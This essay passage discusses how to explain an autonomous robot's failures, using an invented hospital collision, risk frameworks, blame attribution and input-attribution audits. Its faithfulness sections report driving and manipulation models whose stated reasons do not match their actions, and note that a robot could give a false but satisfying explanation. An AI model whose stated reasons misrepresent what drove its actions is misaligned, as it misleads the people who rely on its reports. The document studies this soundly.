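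People do intervene with robots, though, and those interventions suit the format. An entry might record that the night nurse on ward 4 stopped the robot by hand at 22:10 on Tuesday because it had not slowed for a patient with a walking frame. A few such entries could have alerted the hospital weeks before the collision if someone who controlled the robot's route or speed had read them. Ehsan and Riedl also point out that such records don't require access to the model. A hospital could therefore keep them for a vision-language-action model whose weights it has never seen. The records would not reveal that a network had confused "orange" with "dark", as the JetBot's did, unless the failures formed a pattern that people could notice.

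### The sociotechnical gap

These proposals rest on the claim that explanations so often disappoint people who receive them because of the sociotechnical gap, the difference between what people need and what the technology can support. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) takes this claim from work by Ackerman in 2000, who called human activity "flexible and nuanced" and computational mechanisms "rigid and brittle". For explanations, the gap is between what a method can compute and what people have to accomplish with the result. Ehsan and Riedl describe one such gap between how developers expect users to interpret an explanation and how users actually do. They think this happens because developers design for people like themselves.

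They use the word "seams" for mismatches between a design's assumptions and the conditions of its use, as when a team trains a system on North American data and a customer uses it in South Asia. They don't expect engineers to remove every seam, so they advise showing people the seams, much as a map of the weak spots in a home's WiFi lets the residents avoid them. The hospital could post a notice on the ward that the robot detects walking frames poorly, and staff could then walk beside patients who use them.

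Some critics agree that the gap exists but doubt the proposed remedy. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) accepts that studying the gaps may produce a better map of the tensions, but questions whether it will resolve the problems of explainable AI as a whole, and calls for a shift toward reliable AI systems. The 2025 survey of clinical decision support makes the narrower point that a system with explanations might not always bridge the gap better than one without them. In the hospital case the critics have a point, since a notice on the wall is a poor substitute for a robot that brakes. But a notice could be posted the same day, and someone has to know about the mismatch before anyone can post the notice or fix the robot.

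### Five sources of risk

Social transparency records what users did, but it doesn't cover the test programme, the regulator or the pressure to meet a deadline. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) offers a framework for these. Macrae coded 48 public documents about the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 and grouped the contributing factors under five sources of risk, which together include 24 patterns of failure. The table summarises his definition of each source and gives one of its patterns and an invented example from the hospital.

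| Source of risk | Where the risk arises | One of Macrae's patterns | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Interactions between parts of the technical and social system | Vigilance dependency: safety relies on constant human watchfulness | The hospital counts on busy nurses to stop the robot if it fails to brake |
| Organisational | Social processes and working conditions | Governance gap: nobody sets and monitors safety standards | Nobody had to approve the move to the ward |
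| Technological | What the machine can and cannot do | Capability constraint: designers limit a safety function to improve other performance | Engineers softened the braking so that vials would not tip over |
| Epistemic | How people gain knowledge of the system or remain ignorant of it | Learning lag: incidents pile up faster than staff can review them | Reports of near misses sat unread |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs and habits | Concern quashing: leaders discourage staff from raising concerns | A manager told a worried porter that the robot had passed its tests |

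Technology is one of the five, so an account built on this framework includes the robot's computation. Macrae also stresses that the patterns reinforce one another. A hospital that judges the robot by deliveries per hour has reason to raise the robot's speed and to ignore complaints that it goes too fast.

Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on one crash and partly on press reports. In a later article, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, he extends it to medical AI, using interviews with developers, clinicians, managers and regulators. In *Applying the "SOTEC" framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, Winter, Downer and colleagues (2024) used it on a swarm of 20 small robots that University of Bristol engineers are developing to carry belongings in a public cloakroom. An earlier risk analysis had found that the robots might collect in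 front of a fire exit. Macrae gives no procedure for applying the framework, so Winter and colleagues devised their own. They took the framework's five sources of risk to the swarm's engineers, collected possible failures with them, built the failures into scenarios and drew up requirements for regulators.

### An inquiry on the ward

An inquiry into the hospital collision could begin by finding out who changed the robot's route and speed limit. Suppose a pharmacy manager asked for the new route so that urgent medicines would arrive sooner, and a technician at the manufacturer raised the speed limit remotely. Neither of them had to ask the ward. The lidar finding is still true, but the procedure also needs fixing, because it lets two people who never visit the ward change how fast a robot moves through it.

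An audit may show that the policy responds badly to walking frames, but it won't show why the training recordings contained so few. Ehsan and Riedl similarly argue that the demographic make-up of the training data can explain why a facial recognition system misclassified women of colour more often. Perhaps the manufacturer recorded in its own offices and in service corridors, where patients don't go. If so, people on crutches, people pushing drip stands and small children are probably missing as well. Adding a few hundred walking frames to the data would help prevent a repeat of the last accident, but recording on wards would also help prevent accidents involving these other groups.

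The inquiry would also ask who knew about the risk. Suppose nurses had twice seen the robot brush past a frame. They could press the stop button, but only the facilities department could take the robot off the ward, and the incident form had no place to record an event without an injury. Macrae found reports of a similar weakness at Uber, where staff with safety concerns could not halt testing. A record of near misses matters more for a robot than for most equipment because nobody can read the robot's policy, so there are few other warnings.

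### The moral crumple zone

Including people in an explanation can also make it worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator tends to get the blame for an accident in an automated system, even when they had little control. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver.

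One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, misled by their other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse, but she objects that this account left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had known about the clogged filters.

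Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot returned control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

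People sometimes blame the machine rather than its operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain.

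The nurse on the ward is in the same position as the pilot. If the hospital's rules say that staff supervise the robot, the first report may state that she failed to do so. Her best protection is a technical record, which might show that the patient stepped out two metres ahead of a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second, leaving her two and a half seconds to notice, cross the corridor and press the button. To be socio-technical in Macrae's or Elish's sense, then, an explanation that mentions a person must also describe what that person could see and do, and who arranged things that way.

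### No stopping point and no test

Critics can object that an inquiry of this kind never ends. The manager raised the speed because the pharmacy was behind, the pharmacy was behind because it was short of staff, it was short of staff because of the budget, and the causes could be traced back as far as the last election. They can also object that every organisation has some haste and some unread complaints, so an investigator who looks for them after an accident will find them.

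The first half of this objection applies to technical explanations too. The policy braked late because of its weights, which came from its training, which came from somebody's choice of data. Love and colleagues' search for counterfactuals sometimes returned 37 explanations for one decision. In both cases, it is sensible to stop at the point where somebody could have acted differently and changed the outcome. Ehsan and Riedl judge how useful an explanation is by what its user can do with it, which they call actionability, and this test leads to much the same rule. The nurse, the manager and the regulator will each stop at a different point. The risk is that an inquiry paid for by the hospital may stop before it reaches the hospital's budget.

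*Sociotechnical attributes of safe and unsafe work systems* raises the question of whether any features reliably distinguish safe work systems from unsafe ones, and notes that researchers have studied averted accidents and long periods of safe operation much less than accidents. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether time pressure causes collisions or is simply present in every hospital. Explanations also depend on the investigators' choice of theory. *It's time to step it up*, a paper on safety investigations in healthcare, summarises several theories. Investigators using Turner's theory of man-made disasters look for warnings that people missed while an accident was incubating, whereas those using normal accident theory look at how complex and tightly connected the system is. Two competent teams could therefore explain the same collision differently and each find support. Winter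 and colleagues openly prefer plausibility to probability when judging scenarios. That standard is reasonable for imagining what might go wrong before a robot is in use, but weak for deciding what went wrong in an actual collision.

Still, many socio-technical claims can be tested, because the decisions they cite affected the robot through something physical. Engineers can set the limit back to 0.5 metres per second, push a dummy with a walking frame out of the same doorway, and see whether the robot stops in time. This test intervenes on a management decision, in the sense the technical view requires. They can also count the walking frames in the training recordings, add more and retrain. A hospital with a dozen wards could lower the limit on six of them, chosen at random, and compare how often nurses press the stop button. Claims such as "the hospital had a culture of haste" are harder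 to test, so an inquiry would do better to present them as suggestions for where to look next than as findings.

### Many hands

The last objection is that if everybody contributed to the accident, nobody is responsible for it. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of many hands and used the Therac-25 as an example. So many programmers and executives had a part in that machine that it became hard to see what the key individuals were responsible for. A manufacturer could welcome a socio-technical explanation for this reason, since blaming "the system" would do the company less damage than blaming its detector.

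Defenders can answer that the narrow account doesn't assign responsibility any better, and often assigns it to the wrong person, as at Three Mile Island. A wider account at least records the manager's decision and the manufacturer's choice of data alongside the nurse's two and a half seconds. Social transparency goes further, because "who" is the first thing it records. But a log with names can become a list of people to blame, and it will mostly contain the staff who use the robot, not the engineers who trained it. Nurses who realise this may stop writing in it.

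The objection does expose a weakness in Macrae's framework. "Governance gap" and "learning lag" name conditions, and a report can list all 24 patterns without mentioning anyone who should have acted. The framework also doesn't specify how much each pattern contributed. The remedy is to name the responsible person wherever there is one. For example, the pharmacy manager requested the route, the technician entered the speed, and the head of facilities had the authority to withdraw the robot. Where nobody had the duty to approve a change, the inquiry can name the executive who could have created that duty.

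## The view that an explanation must suit the person who asks

On a third view, an explanation is something one party gives another, and it succeeds only if the listener comes to understand what puzzled them. Suppose the inquiry has named the pharmacy manager, the technician and the head of facilities, the engineers have confirmed the lidar finding, and the patient has received both documents. She still wants to know why the robot didn't stop for her, so on this view nobody has explained it to her yet.

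A communicative explanation depends on who is listening, so its content can change from one listener to the next even when the facts stay the same. A socio-technical explanation covers the people who shaped the event, and it is the same for a nurse as for a regulator. A communicative explanation can be purely technical, as when one engineer tells another which lidar returns were missing. A thorough account of the hospital's management can fail the patient if she mainly wanted to know whether she can safely walk to the bathroom. Social transparency, the record of how colleagues used a system, gives an explainer more material, but someone still has to decide which part of it the listener needs.

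The argument for this view starts from Miller's finding that why-questions contain an unspoken contrast. If he is right, knowing about the robot isn't enough to tell what would answer a question, because the answer also depends on the contrast the asker has in mind. An engineer who guesses that contrast wrongly may give a true answer to a question the patient didn't ask.

### Closing the gap between two plans

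Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, express this idea as a formula. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user might ask what it is doing (fetching a drink from the pantry), how the drink will be cold (the robot will add ice), or why it is going that way. One answer to the last question is that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning.

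Let Π stand for the robot's decision-making space: the situations it distinguishes, the actions open to it, and where each action leads and at what cost. A planning algorithm A takes Π and a constraint τ, such as a demand for the cheapest plan, and produces a plan π. The robot also keeps an estimate of the user's version of each, marked here with a raised U. In slightly simplified notation, the robot needs to explain itself when

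A(Π, τ) = π but Aᵁ(Πᵁ, τᵁ) ≠ π

and an explanation is a piece of information ε such that

Aᵁ(Πᵁ + ε, τᵁ) = π

The robot looks for information to add to the user's understanding of the situation so that the user, planning in their usual way, would arrive at the robot's plan. In the example, the user believes there is a cold drink in the refrigerator. Once the user learns that it is gone, going to the pantry makes sense. Repeating the plan ("I am going to the pantry") would not count as an explanation, because the user would still believe the drink is in the refrigerator.

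Sakai and Nagai derive four requirements from this. The robot must have a decision-making space that people can interpret, estimate the user's decision-making space, find the ε that closes the gap between the two, and express it in words or pictures. The last step can fail even when the others succeed, because the user acts on their own interpretation of the words. For example, telling an adult to open the front door is enough, but a toddler whose parents always open it may need to hear about the key and which way to turn it.

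On this view, explanation is therefore a two-way process. The explainer guesses what the other person believes, offers an explanation, watches how those beliefs change and guesses again. Sometimes the explainer's own model changes too. Suppose a technician tells the patient that the robot did not detect her walking frame, and she replies that it stopped for her yesterday. Her reply shows that the first answer missed her point. If she was in a wheelchair yesterday, her reply may also be evidence about what the robot can detect.

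This account of conversation is attractive, but it is hard to implement in a robot. A VLA that turns pixels into wheel commands has no ready-made list of situations and actions that a patient would recognise. Modelling the listener is harder still. The simplest version of the formula assumes that the user plans as the robot predicts and only lacks some facts, and Sakai and Nagai consider a fuller estimate very difficult.

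The formula also doesn't require ε to be true. If the brother had drunk nothing, and the robot had gone to the pantry because the refrigerator was missing from its map, the story about the brother would still lead the user to expect a trip to the pantry, so it would satisfy the formula while misinforming the user. This problem is more serious because, as Sakai and Nagai report, people tend to assume that robots don't lie and that their knowledge is correct. They also cite research showing that people prefer explanations with fewer causes, so a robot that aims to satisfy its listener has a reason to leave causes out.

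### What people say they find useful

In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations from an imagined household robot. Each participant read descriptions of 28 actions, such as preparing a meal, each with one explanation. Some explanations gave the belief that prompted the action ("It was close to a usual mealtime"), some gave the goal, some gave both, and some only restated the action. Participants rated how much each explanation helped them understand the action, from 1 to 7. Everyone saw seven explanations of each kind, so the total for each kind could range from 7 to 49.

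| Explanation | Median total | Median divided by seven |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief only | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal only | 36 | 5.1 |
| Action restated | 20 | 2.9 |

The low score for restated actions fits Sakai and Nagai's claim that a plan doesn't explain itself. Kopecka and colleagues report test statistics but no standardised effect size. Those statistics can be used to calculate Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between participants' rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). W is about 0.45 for all four kinds of explanation and about 0.21 for the three that give a reason, so participants mostly agreed that some reason is better than none.

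The study gives less support to the idea that a robot should fit its explanation to each listener. About 64% of participants rated the combined explanation highest or joint highest. Kopecka and colleagues also measured seven traits and attitudes, including anxiety about the robot and enjoyment of effortful thinking. A one-unit rise in any of these was associated with a change of less than one point in the total score for combined explanations. Giving everyone both a goal and a belief would therefore suit most participants, and the designer wouldn't need to estimate anything about them. However, the participants read short texts about harmless chores. A patient with a bruised hip might differ more from the engineer than these participants differed from one another.

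Expertise seems to matter more in a study of online adverts, which did not involve robots. In *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues showed adverts to 350 people in the UK, with an explanation of each recommendation. The technical version listed five factors with percentage weights. The social version either said that a regulator had certified the system or promised to protect the user's data. A combined version added one sentence about the user's earlier searches. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.32 and a standard deviation of 1.18.

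The version participants trusted most depended on how they rated their own digital skill (Wald χ² = 40.6, 4 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). People who called their skill "satisfactory" trusted technical explanations least, those who called it "excellent" trusted them most, and the group in between trusted all three versions about equally. Participants trusted combined explanations more than purely social ones. Kroeger and colleagues give no standardised effect size and call the differences relatively small. Their least skilled group had only about 62 people, all comfortable enough online to take paid surveys.

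Some of the social versions may not have been explanations at all. A certificate from the Information Commissioner's Office may be a good reason to trust a system, but it doesn't explain why a particular advert appeared. Everyone was shown the same adverts, so the sentence about earlier searches did not describe the participant's real searches, but it still affected people's trust. Kroeger and colleagues acknowledge that winning trust does not make a system trustworthy.

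Neither study asked participants to spot false explanations or to predict what the system would do next, which is the test that Sakai and Nagai's formula implies. Usefulness ratings don't measure either ability. An explanation can be plausible but wrong, as was the engineering students' guess that the JetBot had learned to recognise orange. To test communicative explanations properly, researchers would have to give some participants false ones and count how many they caught.

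### Where a robot's stated reasons come from

The main objection to the communicative view is that a robot can now give a fluent reason that suits the person asking but has little to do with why it acted. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision, and it depends partly on how the robot generates the explanation.

Some robots use a separate language model to explain their actions. The model reads logs or images after the action and writes an answer. That answer can't have caused the action, since it came later, and its accuracy depends on the logs and how well the model interprets them. In the HEXAR comparison, the single language model had all the robot's logs, but some of its answers still included false statements.

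Other robots generate their reasons before they act. A reasoning VLA receives an observation o, generates a passage of text z one fragment at a time, and then computes an action a. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write this as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The last term contains o as well as z, so the camera images can influence the action directly as well as through the text. Training may produce a network that relies on the direct route, with the text having little or no effect on the action.

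Training often does little to prevent this. Engineers first train the model on human driving or manipulation annotated with reasons, then use reinforcement learning to reward good actions. This second stage rewards the text mainly for its effect on the action. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare 200 outputs from Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs, before and after this stage. The planned paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

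Some researchers distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the action, from faithful reasoning. Their strict standard tests faithfulness by intervention. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text, the car must plan a right turn, with no way for information from the images to bypass the text and restore the original plan. An easier check is whether the text agrees with the scene, with itself and with the action. A faithful policy would pass, but so could one that computes its action separately and generates a matching explanation.

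Some models fail even the less demanding check. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text responded appropriately to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and its planned path did in 15.4%, but both did so for the same reason in only 4.6%. In one scene, the text stated that the car would yield to a cyclist, but the planned path had it steer without slowing. A planner the team trained for consistency reached 7.6%. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, though it amounts to about five successes compared with three. None of these models had been trained on generated images, which may partly explain the low scores.

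### A test in fog, noise and darkness

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) examined an earlier version, Alpamayo R1, which outputs a short reason and a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios, first with clean images and then under eight perturbations: darkening, brightening, light fog, heavy fog and four levels of random noise. This gave 15,968 comparisons between clean and perturbed runs.

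The stated reason changed in 5,443 of the cases. In those cases, the perturbed path deviated from the clean path by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres where the reason stayed the same. In a typical failure, the reason changed from keeping distance from the vehicle ahead to keeping the lane because nothing needed attention.

A reason counted as changed if even one word differed, although almost all the changes (98.9%) altered an action word or an object. The 21.8 metres is a norm computed over the whole path, the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points, and not the car's distance from its proper place. If the gap were the same at every point, 21.8 metres would correspond to about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. The average distance from the path the human driver took rose much less, from 2.00 to at most 2.30 metres.

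The data would look the same whether the car drove differently because it reasoned differently or because fog hid the vehicle ahead and separately altered the text and the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link "correlational rather than causal", because the two outputs may share earlier computations without either controlling the other. The link also holds within each perturbation taken alone, so the heavier noise in some perturbations doesn't fully explain it. But a scene that is hard to read could still disrupt both outputs. On the ladder of causation, the evidence shows only association. Showing that the reasons affect how the car drives would require keeping the images fixed and changing only the reasons.

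In one experiment, Priyadershi and Frtunikj stopped the model from generating its reasons, and its average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. Generating text therefore seems to help, but this doesn't show that the text's meaning helps, because the extra computation might be useful whatever the text means. The researchers note that a stronger test would substitute dummy text of the same length.

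A change in the model's stated reason could serve as an alarm even without causing anything. It caught about 65% of the large deviations, and 83% of its alarms were correct. But the alarm needs a clean version of the same image for comparison, which a car in real fog doesn't have. A passenger would be no better able to detect a problem, because the model's explanations were just as confident when the images were badly degraded.

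### Changing only the words

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) discusses earlier work in which driving models planned well without generating any reasoning, which led the earlier researchers to call the text a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". But comparing models trained with and without reasoning doesn't show what a single trained model does when the meaning of its reasoning text changes.

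*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two models. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but its text cited the green light for traffic going straight on. When the team substituted text that called for a stop, the model planned to slow towards a stop. They then built a monitor that estimates how likely the text is to be correct while the model is still writing it, and favours better continuations when the estimate is low. They did not change the driving model, so any difference in its driving had to come through the text.

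An AI judge rated 90.0% of the reasons correct, up from 75.9%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the number with collisions fell from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%). Across all 888 drives, the fall was small and not statistically significant. This is the best evidence so far that a robot's stated reasons can affect what it does, but it doesn't show a close link between individual statements and movements. Karnik and colleagues counted 6,066 statements about braking on the difficult drives, up from 2,701, and the total loss of speed after them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. If those totals are simple sums, the robot slowed by an average of only a few millimetres per second after each statement.

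*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports contrary evidence on the same model. In a probe of a single scene, replacing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text prescribing contradictory manoeuvres left its path unchanged. This shows that the reasoning text doesn't always affect the path, though one scene can't overturn a result from hundreds of drives.

The second model was DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm and generates a passage of reasoning before each group of ten actions. The monitor also improved this model's reasoning, raising the accuracy of its claims about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%. The model's success rate over 1,509 attempts barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. Karnik and colleagues then replaced the reasoning text entirely and ran the same 100 attempts with each replacement.

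| Text given to the policy | Attempts that succeeded | Edited action groups in which the gripper command changed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Its own reasoning with the actions reversed ("release" for "grasp") | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No reasoning | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, though with 100 attempts the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points. The last column shows that the text did influence the gripper. But gibberish changed its commands slightly more often than reversing the stated action did, so the influence had little to do with the text's meaning. Similarly, when the original text described a grasp or a release, the fingers moved as described 9.0% of the time and the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In the remaining cases they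 barely moved, which may not contradict the text if it was describing a grasp several steps ahead.

The same policy can depend heavily on its reasoning text in other conditions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that when a wrong instruction lowered the policy's success rate, correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the loss. The two results are compatible if the policy relies on its reasoning mainly when nothing else identifies the goal. In Karnik and colleagues' test the instruction was correct, so the reasoning may have added little. If so, faithfulness isn't a fixed property that a manufacturer could certify once, because the same model's reasoning may affect its actions in some situations but not others.

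### What the patient can be told

A defender of the communicative view can accept all of this. The view doesn't require the robot to give the explanation, or the explanation to come from the robot's own text. An engineer can test the collision first, and then someone who knows the patient can choose which findings to tell her and how. Sakai and Nagai's formula works for this purpose if we add the condition that ε is true of the robot. The communicative view then depends on the technical view for its content whenever the question is about the robot's computation, and on an inquiry whenever the question is why the robot was on the ward.

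The extra condition matters because people act on what they hear. If the patient is told that the robot failed to detect her frame, she may ask a nurse to walk beside her, or switch to a wheelchair. But if the robot was actually still carrying out actions it had computed before she came through the door, neither precaution would help much, and she would have been better off being told that the cause was not yet known.

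The listener can also help the engineers decide what to compare, since a policy has thousands of inputs at each moment. The patient complained that the robot stopped for a nurse and not for her, so the engineers can start by comparing the recordings of those two encounters. An audit that began with the sensor logs might miss this comparison.

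## How an audit identifies the inputs that drive a decision

To find out why the robot stopped for the nurse but not for the patient, engineers can alter the inputs the policy received and measure how its behaviour changes. The result is an attribution, which is a number or map showing how much each input contributed. The audit goes roughly in this order.

1. Fix the decision and its contrast. "Why did it hit her?" is too vague to test. The engineers might ask instead why the policy kept commanding 0.8 metres per second after the patient stepped out, when it had commanded a stop for the nurse.
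2. Choose the units. An audit can credit a whole sensor, a region of an image, or one input during one span of time. Testing whole sensors is quick, but "the camera mattered" gives an engineer little to repair.
3. Recover the logged inputs. If the policy computes a new chunk of actions every 0.8 seconds and the patient stepped out two and a half seconds before the impact, three or four sets of inputs cover the whole encounter. The robot must have saved them, and the engineers need the same version of the policy. They should first replay everything unaltered. If the replayed robot usually stops for the patient, either the reconstruction is missing something or the collision was a rare event.
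4. Intervene. The engineers change one input and hold the others fixed. The policy expects a complete set of numbers, so they cannot simply leave a gap. They have to choose a replacement value, such as a black frame, a blurred image or an average.
5. Measure the effect, either on the next action or on the outcome (did the robot stop?).
6. Repeat with other inputs, combinations of inputs, replacement values and random seeds. Many policies draw their actions partly at random, so a single replay proves little.

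*Explaining by Removing* (2020) brings many attribution methods into one framework and defines each by three choices: how it removes an input, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. Two competent auditors who make different choices can therefore rank the same sensors differently, so a report that gives only the ranking is hard to check.

Sometimes the engineers don't know which decision to audit. An earlier swing around a trolley may have caused the collision by turning the camera away from the patient. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failures in software agents, offers a procedure they could borrow. They would return to one step, let the same policy draw its action again, run everything forward from there, and compare how often each outcome occurs. If redrawing the swing changes how often the robot hits someone, and redrawing the later speed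 commands does not, the swing is the decision to explain.

### Gradients

The attributions that take the least computation don't use a replacement value. A gradient measures how much a network's output would change if one of its inputs changed very slightly, and software can compute it for every input in a single pass. *MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2023) used gradients to compare the kinds of input that a household robot receives. Its forerunner, *MAFEA*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, had already separated the contributions of vision, language and the robot's previous action.

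Raw gradients are not comparable across such inputs, because the numbers that represent an image and those that represent a sentence can differ greatly in scale. Jain and colleagues therefore multiply each gradient by the value of the input itself:

αᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Here f(x) is the probability of the action that the policy chose, and xᵢ is one of the numbers that reach the layer where the network combines its inputs. The camera supplies many of these numbers, so the audit merges their αᵢ values into one figure, the square root of the sum of their squares, and reports each input's percentage of the total.

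The audit covered four policies trained on ALFRED, a set of simulated household chores. ET depended mainly on the camera image. MOCA depended slightly more on the instruction, and its attribution moved from the early words to the later ones as the task went on, as one would hope of a robot that follows instructions in order. In another case, a policy correctly decided to pick something up but selected a microwave, a mug and a tomato together. The attribution map for that image marked parts of the microwave more strongly than the tomato.

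Because squaring removes the sign, an input that counted against the action gets as much credit in the percentages as one that counted for it. An input also tends to get a larger share if the designers gave it more numbers in the combining layer. Jain and colleagues accepted this on purpose because they wanted to expose such biases in the design. In two of the four networks, most of the attribution went to the previous action even before any training. An auditor who finds that the camera gets 60% of a policy's attribution should therefore compare that with its share in the untrained network.

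A worse problem for a safety audit is that a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the hospital policy adds the camera's and the lidar's evidence for a person, caps the sum at 1, and brakes if the result is high enough. For the nurse, each sensor contributed 0.8, so the sum of 1.6 was capped at 1. Slightly reducing either sensor's evidence leaves the result at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though the robot would have driven on without the evidence from the two sensors.

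Another method, for automated driving, separates the camera, radar and lidar signals at every layer of a trained perception network, so that each prediction splits into one part per sensor (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*). This suits networks that mix sensor signals thoroughly. The method explains only what the car perceived, so an engineer would still have to trace how that perception affected the steering and brakes.

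### Hiding parts of an image

An auditor can also hide part of the image and run the policy again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, a paper at the ICML conference, turn this into what they call the Interventional Significance Score. Their software divides each camera image into patches and makes a blurred copy. It then generates N random masks, each of which swaps some patches for their blurred versions, and records how far the policy's action moves under each mask. The score of patch i is

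Sᵢ = (1 / N(1 − p)) · Σₖ (1 − mₖᵢ) · ‖âₖ − a*‖²

In this formula, a* is the action computed from the clear image, and âₖ is the action computed under mask k. mₖᵢ is 1 if mask k leaves patch i clear and 0 if the mask blurs it, and p is the probability that a patch stays clear. The score is the average change in the action over the masks that blurred the patch.

Hiding many patches at once has an advantage. If the patient also appears as a reflection in the polished floor, blurring either her or the reflection might change nothing, and only a mask that covers both would reveal that the policy relies on her shape. The price is that an irrelevant patch also scores above zero, because the masks that hide it often hide relevant patches too, so only the ranking is informative. With 100 masks, the number that Zhang and colleagues settled on, a patch that chance happens to hide more often also scores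 a little higher, since the formula divides by the expected number of masks and not the actual one. (They describe p = 0.3 as a keep probability in one place and a masking ratio in another, which leaves it unclear whether a typical mask hid 70% of the image or 30%.)

The squared difference is a reasonable measure if the policy's possible actions cluster around one best action. Zhang and colleagues show that if the cluster is bell-shaped with a fixed spread σ, the squared difference is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

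D = ‖μ − μ̃‖² / 2σ²

where μ and μ̃ are the average actions before and after masking. They acknowledge that the measure breaks down when there are several good actions. If the hospital robot could pass the patient on either side, a trivial change in the image might switch it from left to right. The patches involved would get high scores, although the patient was equally safe both ways.

From these scores they derive the Nuisance Mass Ratio, which measures how much a policy relies on things that ought not to matter. A simulator labels every patch as part of the robot, as something the task needs (such as the cup or the table under it), or as a nuisance, which covers walls, reflections and stray objects. The ratio is

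ρ = E[ |H ∩ Ω| / |H| ]

where H is the set of highest-scoring patches, usually the top 10%, and Ω the set of nuisance patches. A ratio of 0.3 means that, on average, three in ten of the most influential patches were irrelevant.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ratio predicts failure by training π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on 18 simulated manipulation tasks and testing it on those and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at the familiar tasks, 29% at similar new tasks, and 17% at entirely new ones. Across all 41 tasks and five random seeds, the correlation between the ratio and the success rate was −0.77.

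That is a strong correlation, and it would make the ratio a useful warning sign before a robot goes into service. It doesn't show that attention to the background caused the failures. In an unfamiliar scene, a policy may both respond to irrelevant things and fail for some other reason, and the analysis pools familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones. The 10% cut-off also gave the strongest correlation of the five tried. Engineers could test for causation by training a policy to ignore the background and checking whether it succeeds more often on the same tasks.

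Many engineers look instead at attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each part of the input feeds into the network's next calculation. These take one pass to compute, whereas running 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single decision. When Zhang and colleagues altered the background texture, its geometry or patches of it, changes in their own map correlated with changes in the robot's action at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for the attention map. Some of this advantage is built in, because their scores consist of changes in action. But an auditor wants to know about changes in action, and five seconds adds little to an investigation that lasts weeks.

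To use the ratio in the hospital, engineers would have to judge which inputs are a nuisance, and no simulator can make that judgement. A doorway is part of the background for a robot driving down a corridor, but a careful porter slows down at one. If the engineers label doorways as a nuisance, the robot's caution at them will count as a fault in the ratio.

### Removing a sensor, and removing every combination

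Patches of a camera image can't tell the engineers whether the robot needed the camera, since it also had lidar. For that they have to replace whole sensors. Let v(S) be the share of replays in which the robot stops when the policy receives the real data from the sensors in S and replacement values for the rest. The simplest measure is leave-one-out, the loss from replacing a single sensor while all the others work:

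LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N \ {i})

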